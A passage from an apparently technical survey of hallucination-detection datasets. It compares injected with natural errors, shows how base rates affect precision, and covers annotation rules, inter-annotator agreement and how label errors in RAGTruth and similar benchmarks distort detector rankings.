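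In records of agents at work, the models altered one step and then adjusted the later steps to fit. This was harder to do well than editing ordinary text. In samples of 100, human checkers confirmed about 98% of the edits to ordinary text, 92% of those to English agent records and 84% of those to Chinese ones. The agent records are the only closed-domain part of HALUCHECK, because they include the user's request and the tool results. For ordinary text, the detector gets no source and has to judge whether statements are factually true.

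Lin and colleagues injected errors into peer reviews, where the context is the submitted paper. They labelled the role of each sentence in a review so that, for example, a wrong number would appear in a comment on the experiments rather than one on the writing. A language model rewrote the sentence to contain a specified type of error. The model then compared the two versions, and the researchers discarded any rewrite that kept the original meaning. This check confirms that the meaning changed, but the new sentence could still be true of the paper.

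Injection has several advantages. Qiu and colleagues argue that natural errors are infrequent, unpredictable and costly to label, and that they differ between models. Injecting an error takes a few calls to a language model. Researchers know where the error is and what the text should say, so they can label the wrong words without paying annotators to find them. Pairing each edited text with its original gives equal numbers of hallucinated and clean examples. If a test set leaks into the training data of newer models, its creators can generate a new one.

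But Chen and colleagues point out that the labels may be wrong, because a model told to hallucinate may write something correct by mistake, and the supposedly clean examples may contain natural errors. Injected errors can also differ in form from natural ones. In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) tested citation-checking programs, mostly on real bibliographic records they had edited. The edited records rarely had more than one defect, whereas citations that language models had fabricated in published papers usually had several, so here the natural errors may well be easier to detect.

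### Are injected errors easier to detect?

Chen and colleagues ran six detectors on HaluEval and on three datasets of natural errors: RAGTruth's question-answering part, TRIVIA+ and Dolly, a small set of answers from seven models to web-search questions. One of the detectors was Mistral-7B, which they fine-tuned on labelled examples. Each cell gives the F1 followed by the AUROC:

| Detector | HaluEval (injected) | RAGTruth | Dolly | TRIVIA+ |
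| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLM judge | 0.825 / 0.815 | 0.617 / 0.825 | 0.651 / 0.692 | 0.694 / 0.766 |
| LLM judge with three examples | 0.828 / 0.814 | 0.628 / 0.836 | 0.646 / 0.660 | 0.692 / 0.764 |
| LLM judge with optimised prompt | 0.843 / 0.832 | 0.538 / 0.800 | 0.645 / 0.646 | 0.670 / 0.743 |
| SelfCheckGPT with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.869 / 0.906 | 0.346 / 0.586 | 0.667 / 0.733 | 0.675 / 0.795 |
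| SelfCheckGPT with GPT-4-mini | 0.870 / 0.908 | 0.342 / 0.584 | 0.664 / 0.708 | 0.614 / 0.729 |
| Fine-tuned Mistral-7B | 0.996 / 0.999 | 0.671 / 0.871 | – | 0.663 / 0.777 |
| *Flagging every answer* | *0.67 / 0.5* | *0.31 / 0.5* | *0.60 / 0.5* | *0.52 / 0.5* |
| *Share of test answers hallucinated* | *50%* | *18%* | *43%* | *35%* |

The shares in the last row follow from the precision, recall and accuracy that Chen and colleagues report. RAGTruth's share is lower than the 29% for its whole question-answering part because the test portion contains fewer errors.

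Every detector has its highest F1 on HaluEval, and Chen and colleagues conclude that injected errors are easier to detect even when they look natural to people. They also plotted an entailment model's representations of the answers. Hallucinated answers were separate from clean ones in HaluEval but mixed with them in RAGTruth and TRIVIA+.

The plain LLM judge detects RAGTruth's natural errors about as well as HaluEval's injected ones, although its F1 is 0.617 on RAGTruth and 0.825 on HaluEval. It catches 86% of the errors in RAGTruth and 87% in HaluEval, and wrongly flags about 20% and 24% of the clean answers, respectively. Its F1 is lower on RAGTruth only because a smaller share of the answers there contain errors. If errors were as rare in HaluEval as in RAGTruth's test portion, the judge's F1 on HaluEval would be about 0.59. The judge does worse on Dolly and TRIVIA+.

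SelfCheckGPT's AUROC falls from about 0.91 on HaluEval to 0.58 on RAGTruth, where its F1 is barely better than flagging everything would achieve. But its AUROC is between 0.71 and 0.80 on the other two datasets, which also contain natural errors, so the origin of the errors can't be the only cause of these differences.

The fine-tuned detector's drop in F1 is also too large for the base rate to explain. It made so few mistakes on HaluEval that its F1 would stay above 0.98 at RAGTruth's base rate. Context length cannot explain most of the drop either. HaluEval's contexts are short, with a median of 321 characters, compared with about 1,200 for RAGTruth and 2,800 for TRIVIA+. But the detector's F1 was only 0.725 on TRIVIA+ questions with contexts under 1,000 characters, where 40% of the answers were hallucinated.

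Other differences between the datasets could matter more. HaluEval has 20,000 examples, while TRIVIA+ has 3,224. TRIVIA+ takes many of its questions from DROP, which requires arithmetic. Human annotators also make mistakes when they label natural errors, which limits the score any detector can reach. But the most likely explanation is that HaluEval's errors all come from one model following similar instructions. A detector trained on them can learn that model's habits, including giveaways such as how many words an answer shares with the context. The plain judge was not trained on HaluEval, so it could not learn these habits, which fits its similar results on HaluEval and RAGTruth.

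Chen and colleagues compared whole datasets, so their results can't separate the effect of injection from the effects of other differences between the datasets. A cleaner experiment would inject errors into RAGTruth answers and compare them with the natural errors for the same questions and generators.

### Training on injected errors and testing on real ones

Lin and colleagues tested whether detectors trained on injected errors also find real ones. They fine-tuned two models on edited reviews from the machine-learning conference ICLR 2024 and tested them on the 1,161 real reviews from another, NeurIPS 2024. For comparison, they also tested the same models without fine-tuning, along with two larger models.

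| Detector | Errors caught (of 20) | False alarms (of 1,141) | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 14 | 388 | 0.03 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 16 | 264 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3-32B, prompted | 19 | 337 | 0.05 |
| Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned | 20 | 252 | 0.07 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, prompted | 20 | 376 | 0.05 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, prompted | 17 | 3 | 0.85 |

Training on injected errors reduced false alarms. The fine-tuned Qwen3-32B raised 85 fewer than the prompted version and caught one more error, so training did not simply make it less likely to flag errors. Lin and colleagues suggest using it as a first filter, which would leave people 272 reviews to check instead of 1,161. But Claude Opus 4.7, which had no such training, missed three errors and raised only three false alarms. Claude is far more useful unless missing an error is very harmful.

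The evidence that training helps to find more errors is weak, because with only 20 errors, the difference between catching 19 and catching 20 could easily be chance. The sample is also too small to rule out a real difference. Even when a detector catches all 20 errors, the 95% confidence interval for its recall runs from 83% to 100%. Showing that detectors handle real and injected errors equally well would take many more real errors, and collecting those is the work that injection avoids. These errors were also the reviewers' own, and a language model's mistakes about a paper may be different.

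Qiu and colleagues instead asked whether models that are good at detecting injected errors are also good at detecting natural ones. They tested 14 language models as detectors on HALUCHECK and on existing datasets of natural errors. For ordinary text, the models' accuracy on the two correlated at 0.95 in English and 0.87 in Chinese. For agents, the closed-domain part, the correlation was only 0.17, although it was 0.69 for F1. Qiu and colleagues conclude that HALUCHECK can serve as a proxy for natural errors. That seems reasonable for ranking models on ordinary text, but much less so for agents. The 14 models also range from small to very large, which makes high correlations easier to get. And a high correlation does not mean that the scores are equal, so HALUCHECK scores can't be used to predict how many errors a detector will miss in practice.

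Their training experiment also had mixed results. After training on 5,000 examples from HALUCHECK, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B became better at detecting its errors. On other datasets, they improved on Chinese text but got worse on English text and agent records. The English test used questions and correct answers from HaluEval, with false answers that a language model had deliberately written. Training a detector on one team's injected errors can therefore make it worse even at detecting errors injected in another way.

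### Precision at realistic base rates

Datasets with injected errors are usually half hallucinated, which makes a detector look more precise than it will be in use. If $s$ is the detector's sensitivity (another name for recall), $c$ its specificity, which is the share of clean answers it correctly leaves unflagged, and $p$ the base rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{s\,p}{s\,p + (1-c)(1-p)}$$

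Suppose that sensitivity and specificity are both 0.85. That is close to what the fine-tuned Qwen3-32B achieved on injected errors in NeurIPS reviews. For 1,000 answers, the formula gives:

| Base rate | Example | Errors caught | False alarms | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | HaluEval | 425 of 500 | 75 | 0.85 |
| 29.1% | RAGTruth, all question answering | 247 of 291 | 106 | 0.70 |
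| 4.4% | a hypothetical product | 37 of 44 | 143 | 0.21 |
| 1.7% | real peer reviews | 14 of 17 | 147 | 0.09 |

The detector is equally good in every row, but most of its flags are correct at a base rate of 50%, while about ten in eleven are false alarms at 1.7%. For half of its flags to be correct at 1.7%, theशare of clean answers it flags would have to fall from 15% to about 1.5% without it missing more errors. Claude Opus 4.7 flagged only 0.3% of the clean answers in the real reviews.

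Kim and colleagues found the same problem with citation checkers. These look for fabricated references without a supplied text, so the task is not closed-domain, but the same arithmetic applies. In their main test set, where 54% of the references were wrong, DeepSeek-V3.2 had an F1 of 0.73. If only 2% were wrong, which they consider realistic for a conference, fewer than one in 35 of its flags would be correct. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most precise of the language models, about 16% of flags would be correct, and it catches fewer than half of the wrong references. Kim and colleagues also show that, at any base rate, the more precise of two detectors is the one with the higher ratio of the share of errors it catches to the share of clean items it wrongly flags.

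A dataset that is half hallucinated can still be useful if researchers report the share of hallucinations a detector catches and the share of clean outputs it wrongly flags, because readers can then calculate the precision for their own base rate. The calculation assumes that both shares stay the same on real data, and they may not. On NeurIPS reviews with injected errors, the fine-tuned Qwen3-32B caught 85% of the errors and wrongly flagged about 13% of the clean reviews. At the base rate of the real reviews, those shares would give a precision of 0.10. On the real reviews, the model wrongly flagged 22% of the clean ones, and its precision was 0.07.

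## Labelling rules and annotators

Whether an answer is labelled as containing a hallucination depends on the rule the annotator applies. In an experiment with quiz questions, Valjakka and colleagues had GPT-5.4 check 300 answers from Mistral-7B against short reference answers. It marked 297 as hallucinated when the prompt was based on faithfulness to the reference, and 176 when the prompt told it to flag only contradictions and false specific claims. A human annotator who applied the second rule marked 153.

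Judges can also read the same rule differently. With the faithfulness prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 marked only 163 of these answers. Many of the disputed answers seem to have been correct but longer than the reference. When Valjakka and colleagues removed extra details from a set of answers, the share of correct answers that the faithfulness prompt wrongly flagged fell from 53% to 23%. Reference answers in quiz datasets are often only a few words long, so almost any elaboration goes beyond them. A full document supports more of what a model might add. The choice of rule therefore probably matters less in closed-domain work, though it still changes many labels.

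### RAGTruth's four types and two contested rules

Niu and colleagues asked their annotators to mark each hallucinated span and assign it one of four types. A conflict is an intrinsic error and baseless information an extrinsic one, and either can be evident or subtle. These examples are shortened from theirs:

| Type | Context | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evident conflict | Most of the 500 injured people went to Kathmandu by road | A team airlifted them |
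| Subtle conflict | A law covers "disparaging" trademarks | It covers "disqualified" ones |
| Evident baseless information | A restaurant offers takeout | It offers takeout and delivery |
| Subtle baseless information | A recipe says to stir in onions | It says to stir in cooked onions |

In another example, a user asks how to prepare for an ultrasound. The retrieved passage recommends having a 3D ultrasound between weeks 20 and 32 of pregnancy, and adds that the best pictures come between weeks 24 and 30. One model advised going between weeks 20 and 32 "for the best pictures", which the annotators marked as an evident conflict. Both numbers in the answer appear in the passage, so a detector that only checked for numbers absent from the passage would miss the error.

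The line between evident and subtle is hard to draw. Niu and colleagues describe evident conflicts as simple to verify, but a hurried reader could easily miss the one about ultrasounds. They also give an invented happy hour, "daily from 4 pm to 7 pm", as an example of subtle baseless information, although it seems no subtler than the invented delivery service. The distinction between conflicts and baseless information is more reliable.

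The definition of subtle baseless information includes details that the model inferred, but Niu and colleagues' prompt for their LLM judges exempts anything that can be inferred from the context. A judge that follows its prompt can therefore be marked wrong for accepting an inference that the annotators flagged. Measured in characters, GPT-4-turbo found about 50% of the subtle baseless text and 60% of the evident baseless text. The conflicting rules may explain part of this gap, though subtle additions are also harder to notice.

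Niu and colleagues expected disagreement over two of their rules, so they tagged the spans concerned. Under the first rule, a detail that the context does not mention, such as the name of a local official, is a hallucination even if it may be true. They argue that models often get such details wrong, partly because their training data is out of date, and that models in RAG systems are usually instructed not to add unsupported facts. These spans carry the tag `implicit_true`, which means that the statement may be true, not that anyone has confirmed it. The tag applies to 13% of all spans and to 29% of those in answers to questions.

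Under the second rule, reading a null field in a business record as a "no" counts as evident baseless information (tagged `due_to_null`), because the records normally use "False" or "No" for that. The rule is reasonable, since a customer who reads that a bar has no Wi-Fi when the field is empty has been misinformed. But someone who knows that a particular company leaves a field empty to mean "no" would label the same sentence as clean.

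This rule affects some generators far more than others. GPT-4 has 354 hallucinated spans in its business overviews and GPT-3.5-turbo has 384, but 209 of GPT-4's spans come from null fields, compared with 69 of GPT-3.5-turbo's. Without them, GPT-4 would have 145 and GPT-3.5-turbo 315. Anyone can use the tags to exclude these spans, but an answer that also has an untagged span still counts as hallucinated. A detector also needs to be given the rule. Niu and colleagues told their LLM judges that null means unknown, and a judge without that instruction could fail on these spans just because it interprets null differently.

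### Categories for borderline cases

*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2025) gave its annotators categories for borderline cases instead of settling every one by rule. A "questionable" span is one that people could reasonably disagree about, such as "almost 3 hours" for a delay of two hours and 45 minutes. A "benign" span is clearly a hallucination, but common sense, world knowledge or logic supports it, and a reader would accept or even welcome it. Everything else is "unwanted", and the annotators divided unwanted spans into intrinsic and extrinsic errors.

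For TRIVIA+, Chen and colleagues labelled whole sentences using four categories. "Supported" means the article supports the sentence, "Contradicted" means the article contradicts it, and "Not Mentioned" means the article does neither. "Supplementary" is for remarks that don't bear on the question, such as a statement that the answer is based on the model's understanding of the article. Supported and Supplementary sentences count as faithful.

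Their guidelines also limit what annotators may infer or look up. A conclusion that follows from the article by arithmetic or reasoning is Supported. Annotators may look up general terms and concepts, but not specific people, dates or events. In one example, an article about *Toy Story 5* refers to "Docter", and the answer calls him Pete Docter, the Chief Creative Officer of Pixar. The correct label is Not Mentioned, because the article does not name the holder of that post. If two labels seem equally good, annotators choose Contradicted over any other label and Not Mentioned over Supported, so doubtful sentences tend to be labelled as hallucinations.

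Bao and colleagues' categories are looser, and their examples aren't always consistent. One passage names the director and screenwriters of *Finding Dory* without saying that it is a film, and a summary that calls it a film is labelled benign. Another passage, from February 2020, gives the number of confirmed "cases" across China. A summary that calls them cases of a disease is labelled unwanted, although most readers could have worked that out too.

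Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, criticise these categories as too vague to apply consistently. They built their own dataset, VeriGray, from 412 summaries of documents in FaithBench, and labelled all 2,044 sentences. Their main addition is the label "Out-Dependent", for a sentence that the document does not support by itself but does support when combined with outside knowledge. If $E$ stands for that knowledge, then in the notation introduced earlier

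$$R \not\models c \quad \text{and} \quad R \cup E \models c$$

One document says that Jack Nicklaus got his sixth green jacket in 1986, and a summary says that he won the Masters golf tournament six times. A reader can call the summary supported only if they know that the winner receives a green jacket. Ding and colleagues label this summary Out-Dependent, and their annotators had to cite a web page for every such label. All the FaithBench annotators accepted a summary that dated a Booker Prize shortlist to 2014, although the passage says only that it was the prize's 46th year. They may have known the date or not noticed that the passage left it out.

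The new label shows when outside knowledge is used, but annotators still have to decide what counts as outside. Ding and colleagues treat knowledge of language as part of every document, though it is debatable whether "green jacket" is a fact about golf or just an expression golf writers use.

Two of Bao and colleagues' examples show how the schemes differ. In the first, the passage says that President Biden visited Japan today, and the summary says that Joe Biden was in Japan today, adding a first name that is common knowledge. In the second, the passage says that 23% of the students at the University of Mississippi belong to minorities and that its international students come from 90 countries, and the summary infers that the student body is diverse. Only the FaithBench labels below are published. The others come from applying each dataset's written rules, and a real annotator might decide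 differently.

| Dataset | "Joe" Biden | "Diverse" student body |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RAGTruth | Baseless, tagged `implicit_true`: hallucinated | Subtle baseless information: hallucinated |
| FaithBench | Benign: clean | Benign: clean |
| TRIVIA+ | Not Mentioned: hallucinated | Supported: clean |
| VeriGray | Out-Dependent: left out of the yes-or-no test | Implicitly-Supported: clean |

FaithBench defines a benign span as clearly a hallucination, but Bao and colleagues treat benign spans as clean when they test detectors, counting only unwanted and questionable spans as errors. Because these datasets treat common knowledge differently, no detector with a fixed policy on it can score perfectly on all of them.

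Such cases are common enough to change a model's results. On FaithBench, 48% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's summaries contain an unwanted hallucination, which puts the model joint third of ten. If questionable and benign spans also count, the figure rises to 83% and the model drops to seventh, behind the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. These rates are high because the dataset consists of hard cases. In VeriGray, about 6% of GPT-5's sentences are unfaithful, and another 16% either depend on outside knowledge or have more than one reading. Its hallucination rate could therefore be anywhere from about 6% to 22%, depending on which of these sentences count as hallucinations.

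Labels can also depend on whether the answer expresses uncertainty. Under the guidelines of *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), a set of human-labelled answers from 17 models, a wrong answer is a hallucination only if the model presents it as fact. If the model hedges or says that it does not know, the annotators record an ordinary error. This rule is sensible for judging whether a model misleads people about the world. In closed-domain work, however, a hedged claim can still lack support in the context, and the rules of RAGTruth and TRIVIA+ make no general exception for it.

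### How the annotators worked

Niu and colleagues hired annotators through a professional vendor for $25 an hour. All had a bachelor's degree in English, communications or a related field. Each page of the annotation tool showed one context with the answers from all six generators, so annotators had to read the context only once. Two annotators labelled every answer independently, and a third review followed if their labels differed considerably. They agreed on 91.8% of answers and 78.8% of spans. Spans are harder to agree on because annotators have to find the same error and mark roughly the same words. Other researchers have since corrected some of the labels.

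Most of Bao and colleagues' 11 annotators were experts on hallucination detection, and about half had published on hallucination at major conferences. In a trial run, they still had trouble with passages about European sports because they did not know the terms, so the team removed those passages. At least two people labelled each summary, first independently and then after discussing their disagreements. Agreement in the first round was sometimes no better than chance. The discussions raised it substantially, although the team encouraged annotators not to give way if they felt confident. Discussion can correct oversights, but the final agreement does not show how well two people would agree if they worked alone.

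Chen and colleagues trained 18 annotators in two rounds and then measured their accuracy. A single annotator was right about 77% of the time, and two who agreed were right 89% of the time. If annotators made mistakes independently, two who agreed would be right about 92% of the time with two possible labels, and more often with four. The shortfall suggests that annotators tended to make the same mistakes, perhaps because they overlooked the same line in a long article.

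Since one vote was so unreliable, Chen and colleagues collected several. For the first third of the data, two annotators labelled each sentence. If they disagreed, two more voted, and if fewer than three of the four agreed, another two voted, for a total of six. Chen and colleagues then removed several weak annotators and had three of the remaining ones label each sample in the other two thirds.

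To find the weak annotators, they used a statistical model that Dawid and Skene published in 1979. It estimates how reliable each annotator is without needing the correct labels:

1. Take the majority vote on each sentence as a provisional label.
2. Compare each annotator's votes with the provisional labels to estimate how often that person makes each kind of mistake, such as calling an unmentioned claim supported.
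3. Work out the labels again, giving more weight to annotators who make fewer mistakes.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

Suppose one annotator is right 90% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time, and both labels are equally likely before anyone votes. The first annotator labels a sentence unsupported and the other two label it supported. The probability of these votes is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 if the sentence is unsupported and 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036 if it is supported. The model therefore gives an 80% probability that the sentence is unsupported, whereas a majority vote would label it supported.

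The model assumes that annotators make mistakes independently. If most of them misread a guideline in the same way, the one who understood it will look unreliable, and a team that removes the lowest scorers may remove its best annotator. Chen and colleagues reduced this risk by personally checking annotations during the training and correcting systematic errors.

Some teams use a model to label the data, as Ridder and Schilling did with GPT-4o for most of HalluRAG. This is much cheaper than human labelling, but the GPT-5.4 experiment shows why they needed to compare a sample of the model's labels with human labels made under the same rule.

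### Turning sentence labels into answer labels

Many detectors judge whole answers, so sentence or span labels have to be combined into one label per answer. In all three datasets, the answer gets the worst label among its parts. In RAGTruth, a single hallucinated span makes the answer hallucinated. In TRIVIA+, an answer is unfaithful if any sentence is Contradicted or Not Mentioned. Bao and colleagues call this "worst-pooling" and rank "questionable" as worse than "benign".

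Chen and colleagues illustrate the rule with a three-sentence answer about the Battle of Gettysburg. The article supports the dates in the first sentence and the description of the battle as a turning point in the third. The second sentence puts casualties at over 50,000, but the article says only that no other battle of the war had more. That sentence is labelled Not Mentioned, so the whole answer is labelled unfaithful, just as it would be if everything in it were invented.

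Under this rule, long answers are more likely to count as hallucinated even if the model makes no more errors per sentence. If each sentence has probability $q$ of containing a hallucination, independently of the others, then an answer with $n$ sentences has probability

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

of containing at least one. For $q = 0.05$, that is 5% for one sentence, 23% for five and 40% for ten. Annotators' mistakes add up in the same way. If they wrongly flag one clean sentence in twenty, 40% of perfectly clean ten-sentence answers will end up with the wrong label.

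Treating hallucinations in different sentences as independent is a simplification, since one mistaken assumption can cause errors in several sentences. In VeriGray, however, Ding and colleagues found no clear sign that a hallucinated sentence makes the next one more likely to be hallucinated. The summaries in their data are fairly short, and the result could differ for long chains of reasoning.

In RAGTruth, longer answers tend to contain more hallucinated spans, so labelling whole answers can make a model with longer answers seem more prone to hallucination. On the question-answering task, the longest third of answers have 0.87 hallucinated spans on average, compared with 0.21 for the shortest third. Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B both have 0.59 hallucinated spans per hundred words on this task, but 52% of Llama's answers count as hallucinated, compared with 38% of Mistral's, mainly because Llama's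 are roughly 70% longer.

The strictest-label rule still makes sense if one unsupported claim is enough to make an answer unsafe, as it may be in medicine. For other uses, a team might prefer to measure the share of unsupported sentences. Chen and colleagues promise to release their sentence labels so that others can try different rules.

### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement, such as RAGTruth's 91.8%, can look high when annotators are barely better than chance. Suppose that two annotators label 100 answers and each marks ten as hallucinated:

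| | Second annotator: hallucinated | Second annotator: clean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First annotator: hallucinated | 5 | 5 |
| First annotator: clean | 5 | 85 |

The two annotators agree on 90 of the 100 answers, but most of those are clean answers that almost anyone would leave unmarked. Of the 15 answers that at least one annotator marked, both marked only five. If each had marked ten answers at random, they would still have agreed on about 82.

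Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

If the annotators marked answers independently, the chance that both would mark a given answer is 0.1 × 0.1, and the chance that neither would is 0.9 × 0.9, so the agreement expected by chance, $p_e$, is 0.82. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement. If each annotator had marked half of the answers and they still agreed on 90, $p_e$ would be 0.5 and kappa would be 0.80.

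Niu and colleagues report only raw agreement, which is 91.8% overall. Across RAGTruth, 43% of answers are hallucinated. If both annotators marked about that many, they would agree on 51% by chance, which gives a kappa of about 0.83. That is good, but it combines all tasks and generators. GPT-4 hallucinated in only 5% of its answers to questions, and two annotators marking that share at random would agree on about 91% of them. Observed agreement of 91.8% on those answers would therefore mean a kappa of only 0.11. The real agreement there may well be higher, but it cannot be worked out from the overall figure. *Halluscoring 2026* avoids this problem by giving a separate kappa for each of its 17 models, all between 0.94 and 0.98. Its annotators had verified answers and evidence to compare with, which is probably much easier than searching a long article.

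Kappa is also low when a judge gives nearly every answer the same label. GPT-5.4's faithfulness labels for Mistral-7B matched the human labels on 52% of answers, but kappa was 0.02. GPT-5.4 had flagged almost every answer, including all 153 hallucinations. With the other prompt, kappa rose to 0.62. Two human annotators who independently labelled 300 answers in the same study had a kappa of 0.81.

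For more than two annotators, researchers use related measures such as Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha. Chen and colleagues report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.46 for TRIVIA+, in cases with three independent votes. For FaithBench, Bao and colleagues report an alpha of 0.75 for the labels "consistent" and "unwanted". It falls to 0.68 when they add "benign", and to 0.58 when they instead add "questionable" and merge "benign" with "consistent". These drops show that people agree much less about borderline cases, even when they are experts and have talked them over. FaithBench's higher figures don't show that its annotators were better than those of TRIVIA+, because they were calculated after the annotators had discussed their labels, and the 0.75 leaves out the borderline labels.

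## Label errors, annotation units and scoring

Two annotators may agree that an answer has no errors because both missed the same one. RAGTruth's 91.8% agreement between annotators does not rule this out, so several teams have rechecked the labels.

### Errors that RAGTruth's annotators missed

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RT4CHART*, re-annotated 2,675 answers from the test portion of RAGTruth. They changed the labels of 1,546 answers, or 58%, and called the new version RAGTruth-Enhance. The original annotators had found no errors at all in 676 of these answers. Yu and colleagues added 3,540 hallucinated spans, and nearly 90% of them fit one of four patterns:

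| Pattern | Spans added | Context | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unsupported generalisation | 1,367 | Turkey is the easiest place from which to enter Syria | Turkey is a "common route" for people joining a terrorist group there |
| Numerical or logical inconsistency | 900 | An illness affected 100 people: 95 passengers and 5 crew | It affected 100 passengers and 5 crew |
| Inference stated as fact | 621 | To sue for defamation, a fraternity would have to establish damages | The fraternity "cannot demonstrate actual financial harm" |
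| Interference from prior knowledge | 286 | The plaintiff is "Joe Doe" | The plaintiff is "John Doe" |

The wrong number and the wrong name are clear mistakes. Unsupported generalisations and inferences stated as fact make up 56% of the added spans, and whether they count as mistakes depends more on how strict the annotator is. The TRIVIA+ guidelines allow conclusions that follow from the article, so an annotator using them might accept that the easiest way into a country is also a common one.

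To find the errors, Yu and colleagues had a language model judge every answer. If it agreed with the original label, they kept the label. They checked a random 70 of these answers and found at most one mistake, but with so small a sample, up to about 8% of the unreviewed labels could still be wrong. If the model disagreed, two authors reviewed the answer independently and then discussed any differences. The model flagged 1,546 answers, and exactly 1,546 labels changed. Taken literally, this means the reviewers never upheld an original label that the model disagreed with. The model may have been right every time, but reviewers who know that a model has flagged an answer are also more likely to find fault with it.

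Language models tend to flag too many hallucinations in this kind of data. For *LEMON* (2026), Qwen2.5-32B followed RAGTruth's instructions for judges to label answers from three newer models. A check of a sample found mostly false alarms and few missed errors. In *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), three LLM judges flagged 74%, 78% and 98% of 176 answers that RAGTruth records as clean. According to the paper, its data cannot show whether the judges or the annotators were wrong.

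In another re-annotation, RAGTruth++ (Blue Guardrails, 2025), two annotators independently reviewed 408 summaries and answers to questions. The number of hallucinated spans rose from 86 to 865, according to Yu and colleagues. The original annotators almost certainly missed many errors, but the exact number depends on the reviewers and their rules.

### How wrong labels limit a perfect detector

Even a few wrong labels can make a perfect detector look mediocre. Suppose that a detector flags every hallucinated answer in a set of 1,000 and nothing else, while annotators give the wrong label to 5% of the hallucinated answers and 5% of the clean ones:

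| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 4% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hallucinated answers, all flagged | 500 | 40 |
| Hallucinated answers with the right label | 475 | 38 |
| Clean answers labelled hallucinated | 25 | 48 |
| Measured precision | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Measured recall | 0.95 | 0.44 |
| Measured F1 | 0.95 | 0.60 |

At a base rate of 4%, 48 of the 86 answers labelled as hallucinated are really clean, so the detector seems to miss more than half of the errors. Its measured accuracy is 0.95 at both base rates, which hides the problem. In general, if $p$ is the true base rate and $e$ the share of wrong labels, the F1 of a perfect detector is

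$$F_1 = \frac{2p(1-e)}{p + p(1-e) + (1-p)e}$$

For a perfect detector to score 0.95 at a base rate of 4%, annotators could mislabel only about 0.4% of the answers.

The example assumes that annotators miss hallucinations and flag clean answers at the same rate, but most of the errors in RAGTruth's labels seem to be missed hallucinations. RAGTruth-Enhance labels 1.68 times as many answers as hallucinated as the original does. If the new labels are right and include every answer that the original annotators flagged, a perfect detector scored on the original labels would have a recall of 1, a precision of 0.60 and an F1 of 0.75. To score higher, a detector would have to miss some of the same hallucinations as the annotators, which it could learn to do by training on the original labels.

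### Detector rankings on corrected labels

Yu and colleagues do not report scores on the original labels, so readers can't tell from their study whether the new labels changed the ranking of detectors. On the new labels, their own detector, RT4CHART, ranks first with an F1 of 0.845, compared with 0.724 for a commercial detector from Vectara and 0.681 for LettuceDetect. RT4CHART splits an answer into claims and has GPT-4o mini check each one, first against parts of the context and then against all of it.

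But around 60% of the answers count as hallucinated under the new labels, so flagging every answer would give an F1 of about 0.75, higher than Vectara's or LettuceDetect's. RT4CHART leads because of its recall of 0.92, compared with 0.61 for Vectara and 0.55 for LettuceDetect. The reported figures imply that it also wrongly flags more than a third of the clean answers, while LettuceDetect flags about 8%. Because a language model chose which labels to review, the new labels may favour detectors that rely on language models.

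Other studies have compared rankings before and after correcting labels. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) had four language models check 1,749 statements from 14 datasets against their source documents. The researchers then reviewed the 344 statements where at least one model disagreed with the label and three LLM judges approved its reasons. They found that 117 were mislabeled, 159 were ambiguous, and the model was wrong about the other 68.

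MiniCheck, a small model fine-tuned for this task, dropped from second to fifth out of nine after the wrong labels were corrected and the ambiguous statements were removed. Its macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the two labels, on a scale of 0 to 100) rose from 73.4 to 81.2, but OpenAI's o1's rose from 72.7 to 85.4.

Part of this change may come from the method, because a label could change only if a large language model had disagreed with it. If MiniCheck alone disagreed with a wrong label, nobody reviewed the label, and MiniCheck was still marked wrong. Seo and colleagues excluded the four models that had flagged statements from the ranking, but o1 probably makes many of the same judgements as GPT-4o and o3-mini, which are also OpenAI models.

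Seo and colleagues' sample included 100 statements from RAGTruth, 50 of them labelled as supported. After the review, 50 were supported, 43 unsupported and seven ambiguous. If RAGTruth's annotators had missed errors as often as RAGTruth-Enhance suggests, the number of supported statements should have fallen, unless changes in the other direction offset this. Seo and colleagues had already discarded statements that a model classified as unverifiable, so their sample may have been easier to label.

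Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, also reviewed only labels that differed from language models' predictions, but their two reviewers saw neither the original labels nor the predictions. The study sampled 160 examples from each of four datasets and found that between 6% and 21% of the labels were wrong, including 17% for the summaries that Maynez and colleagues had labelled in 2020. On the corrected labels, GPT-4 rose from third to first out of nine as its AUROC increased from 0.81 to 0.93. DeBERTa-v3, a much smaller model, fell from second to eighth as its AUROC dropped from 0.84 to 0.80.

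Nahum and colleagues fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3 on the original labels, so it probably learned some of the annotators' mistakes. A version first trained to recognise entailment did much better, falling only from first to second place.

The evidence is weaker when reviewers see the models' reasoning. Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, reviewed summaries on which GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the original label did not all agree. The two reviewers read both models' explanations before deciding. If they still disagreed after a discussion, the label was settled by majority vote, with one vote for each reviewer, each model and the original label. So if the reviewers remained split and both models opposed the original label, the models' label won. On one of the two datasets, Gemini's accuracy rose from 88% to 96% after the review, but some of that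 gain may come from the procedure.

### Labels made by an LLM judge

To see how labelling by an LLM judge and other sources of label error affect scores, Chen and colleagues made four noisy versions of the TRIVIA+ labels:

- **LLM judge:** a large commercial model labels every answer.
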